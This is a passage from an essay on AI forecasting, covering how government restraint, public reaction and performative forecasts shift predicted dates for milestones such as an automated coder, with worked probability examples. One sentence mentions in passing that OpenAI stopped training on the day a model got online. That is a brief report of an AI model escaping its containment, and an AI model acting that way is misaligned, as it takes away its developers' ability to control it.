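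Governments might also wait until they can no longer stop AI development. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett works at MIRI, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

One of the 15 is society's dependence on AI. As companies, armies and individuals rely on it more, restraint would cause more immediate and visible harm. Investors who paid for data centres expecting better models would also lose money. Governments could reduce the harm by restricting only new models. He considers society's dependence hard to reverse, a view that resembles the second half of the Collingridge dilemma. But adoption can also create opponents, such as people who lose their jobs to AI.

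Better algorithms may be a harder problem. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, so inspectors could look for large groups of chips. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 100 after 6.3 years at the slow rate, or after 1.7 years at the fast one. Inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss it.

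More capable AI could make governments more likely to attempt a slowdown but less likely to succeed. If the chance of an attempt rose from 20% to 50% and then 80% as AI improved, while the chance that an attempt would work fell from 80% to 50% and then 20%, the chance of a successful slowdown would rise from 16% to 25% and then return to 16%. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows when the chance would peak, and Peter Barnett concludes from this that governments should act early. Forecasters also have reason not to assume that a worse scare will always produce a longer delay.

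### What current forecasts assume

Many forecasts of AI progress leave out deliberate slowdown. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that it allowed for non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters had already been leaving them out. A difference between its old and new forecast dates may therefore partly reflect the change in assumptions.

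An unhindered forecast can still include some effects of public reaction. The group's model uses trends in computing capacity, so a loss of investment could make its forecast later even if no government intervened. Lawsuits and local bans may already have affected the trends that forecasters extend into the future, and adding a further delay for the same level of opposition would count it twice.

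Public reaction can also distort a forecast. One of the group's three methods uses revenue to predict when a company will have an automated coder, an AI it would rather keep than its human software engineers. If people bought less AI because they disliked it, but the models kept improving at the same rate, this method would give too late a date for the automated coder.

Survey forecasts also depend on assumptions. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They told the researchers to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median answer was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation.

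Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that the later date also requires economic deployment. That seems to be a mistake, because the survey asked about feasibility in both cases. The 69-year gap is better evidence that wording affects the answers than that society will take that long to adopt the technology.

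Metaculus, a website where people submit and update forecasts, asks when somebody will announce a general AI system that meets certain criteria. Its forecasters have to allow for laws, wars and boycotts, because their forecasts are judged against the actual announcement date. A 2030 forecast on Metaculus is therefore a different prediction from a 2030 forecast by the AI Futures Project.

### Converting an unhindered forecast

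To allow for a possible delay, a forecaster can average the outcomes with and without it. Suppose the unhindered chance of reaching some milestone is 25% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2028. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance of a one-year delay. If the delay happens, AI at the end of 2028 will be where it would otherwise have been at the end of 2027. The chance by the end of 2028 is then

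0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%

If the unhindered chance by the end of 2029 is 65%, the same method gives 59%. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, moves from the end of 2028 to about the middle of 2029. Forecasters sometimes move their medians further than this for other reasons. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its model.

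A delay changes a forecast most when the forecast probability is rising quickly from year to year. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That is a rise of about 4 percentage points a year, so a 40% chance of a one-year delay would lower his 2035 figure by less than 2 points.

The length of the delay matters too. The reactions of 2026 probably delayed progress by a few weeks, and opposition to data centres might add a month or so. In the example above, a six-week delay, even if it were certain, would lower the chance by the end of 2028 only from 50% to about 47%. A forecaster who expects a year's delay is predicting a much stronger reaction than any so far, and should explain what would cause that reaction.

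This calculation treats the delay as independent of how fast AI progresses, which is probably wrong. Fast progress may alarm people and provoke a reaction, but it may also leave them too little time to respond, as in Yudkowsky's basement scenario. The next table shows possible chances of a one-year delay under each of the three assumptions, with an average of 40% in each case.

| When the milestone would arrive unhindered | Chance of this timing | Delay is independent | Speed provokes reaction | Speed outruns reaction |
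|---|---|---|---|---|
| During 2027 | 25% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| During 2028 | 25% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Later | 50% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

These assumptions change the forecast most for the earliest dates:

| Chance that the milestone arrives | Unhindered | Delay is independent | Speed provokes reaction | Speed outruns reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 15% | 7.5% | 20% |
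| By the end of 2028 | 50% | 40% | 37.5% | 40% |

If speed provokes reaction, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is half what the independent calculation gives. The events of 2026 suggest that whether it does depends on who is reacting. OpenAI stopped training on the day a model got online, so companies can respond even to fast progress. More than four months after the Hugging Face breach, Congress had still not legislated. A forecaster might therefore expect short company pauses if AI advances very quickly, and a higher chance of a long legal delay if it takes several years.

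Reactions can also make AI arrive sooner. A government frightened by a rival's progress may subsidise its own developers or remove rules that slow them down. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) calls for models of how developers, users and regulators respond to one another, because small changes in regulation might have large and lasting effects. Until such models have a record of success, it is safer for forecasters to try several assumptions about public reaction than to rely on a single figure for delay.

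### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can itself provoke a reaction. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. A performative forecast is self-defeating if it makes that outcome less likely and self-fulfilling if it makes it more likely.

Suppose the risk of a serious AI accident next year is 0.4 if nobody publishes a forecast. Suppose also that if a respected forecaster publishes a risk estimate of *p*, governments and companies take precautions that lower the true risk to 0.4 − *p*.

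| Published risk | True risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 0% |

Only a forecast of 20% is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people react to it. It solves *p* = 0.4 − *p*. The formula for loops gives the same answer. Each extra percentage point of published risk lowers the true risk by one point, so *g* is −1 and 0.4/(1 − *g*) is 0.2.

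A forecaster might not find 20% by trial and error. After publishing 30% and seeing the risk fall to 10%, she might publish 10%, which would raise the risk to 30% and lead her back to her first forecast. If people reacted half as strongly, so that the true risk was 0.4 − 0.5*p*, repeated corrections would settle at about 27%.

A reader replying to the blog essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that if the true risk changes smoothly with the published one, there is always some forecast that stays correct after it is published. But governments often act only when a risk passes some threshold. Suppose the true risk is 40% unless the published risk reaches 25%, in which case emergency rules lower it to 10%. Every forecast below 25% is then too low, and every forecast of 25% or more is too high. The reader considers such cases unusual. They may be fairly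 common in AI policy, where companies' own rules for dangerous capabilities depend on thresholds, although uncertainty about whether officials will act makes the drop in risk at the threshold less sharp.

A self-consistent forecast may not be the most useful one. In the table, publishing 40% would prevent the accident, but the forecaster would look wrong. A forecaster who cares more about safety than accuracy has a reason to exaggerate, and readers who notice will start to discount the warnings. The essay recommends conditional forecasts instead. The forecaster could say the risk is 40% without new precautions and 10% with a particular set of them. Both statements can be true whatever people decide, and together they show how much the precautions would reduce the risk.

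Moore's law is the best-known example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. The industry used the prediction to plan its research, and companies knew they would lose ground if they fell behind it. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as Sarma and colleagues recount. By one estimate, maintaining the pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

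When a forecast is self-fulfilling, its accuracy is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Suppose chips would improve by 8% a year without a published forecast, but companies treat the forecast as a target, and each percentage point in it adds 0.8 points of improvement. A forecast of 30% then produces improvement of 32%, and a forecast of 50% produces 48%. The two forecasts are 20 points apart, yet each misses by only 2 points, so the forecaster could look accurate without understanding chips well.

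Forecasts of rapid AI progress could speed it up by attracting investors and engineers, or slow it down by persuading legislators to intervene. Forecasters may also try to influence the result themselves. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published proposals for controlling the pace of American AI development, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. If Congress adopted such proposals and AI arrived later than the group had forecast for unhindered development, the delay would not show that the forecasts had been wrong.

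### Making forecasts useful

Forecasters should first state the condition precisely. "As fast as is technically feasible" is hard to check, because almost any late arrival can be blamed on some hindrance. Drago's objection to the determinists applies here too. A better condition would be that no government or leading company stops frontier training for more than three months in total before the end of 2028. Forecasters should also give the probability that the condition holds, and a second forecast in case it does not. Readers can then calculate an overall probability, and the forecaster has fewer excuses if the predicted date is wrong.

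The direction and pace of AI progress need separate forecasts because public reaction can affect one without the other. If the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising at its recent rate, it will reach 180 in about August 2027. A ban on AI companions for children would change what companies may sell, but it would be no reason to change that date. A long freeze on permits for data centres might delay later gains without changing what a chatbot may say to a child.

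Forecasters should also name the events that would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or that automates more than half of AI research. Both are signs of faster progress, so a forecaster interested in public reaction needs to watch for other events too. For early 2027, these include whether Anthropic begins its postponed training in January and whether Texas imposes a new moratorium on data centres. It is best to write down in advance how far each event would move the forecast. Someone who has already decided that a six-month freeze in Texas would delay a milestone by one month is less likely to add a year to the forecast after reading a dramatic headline.
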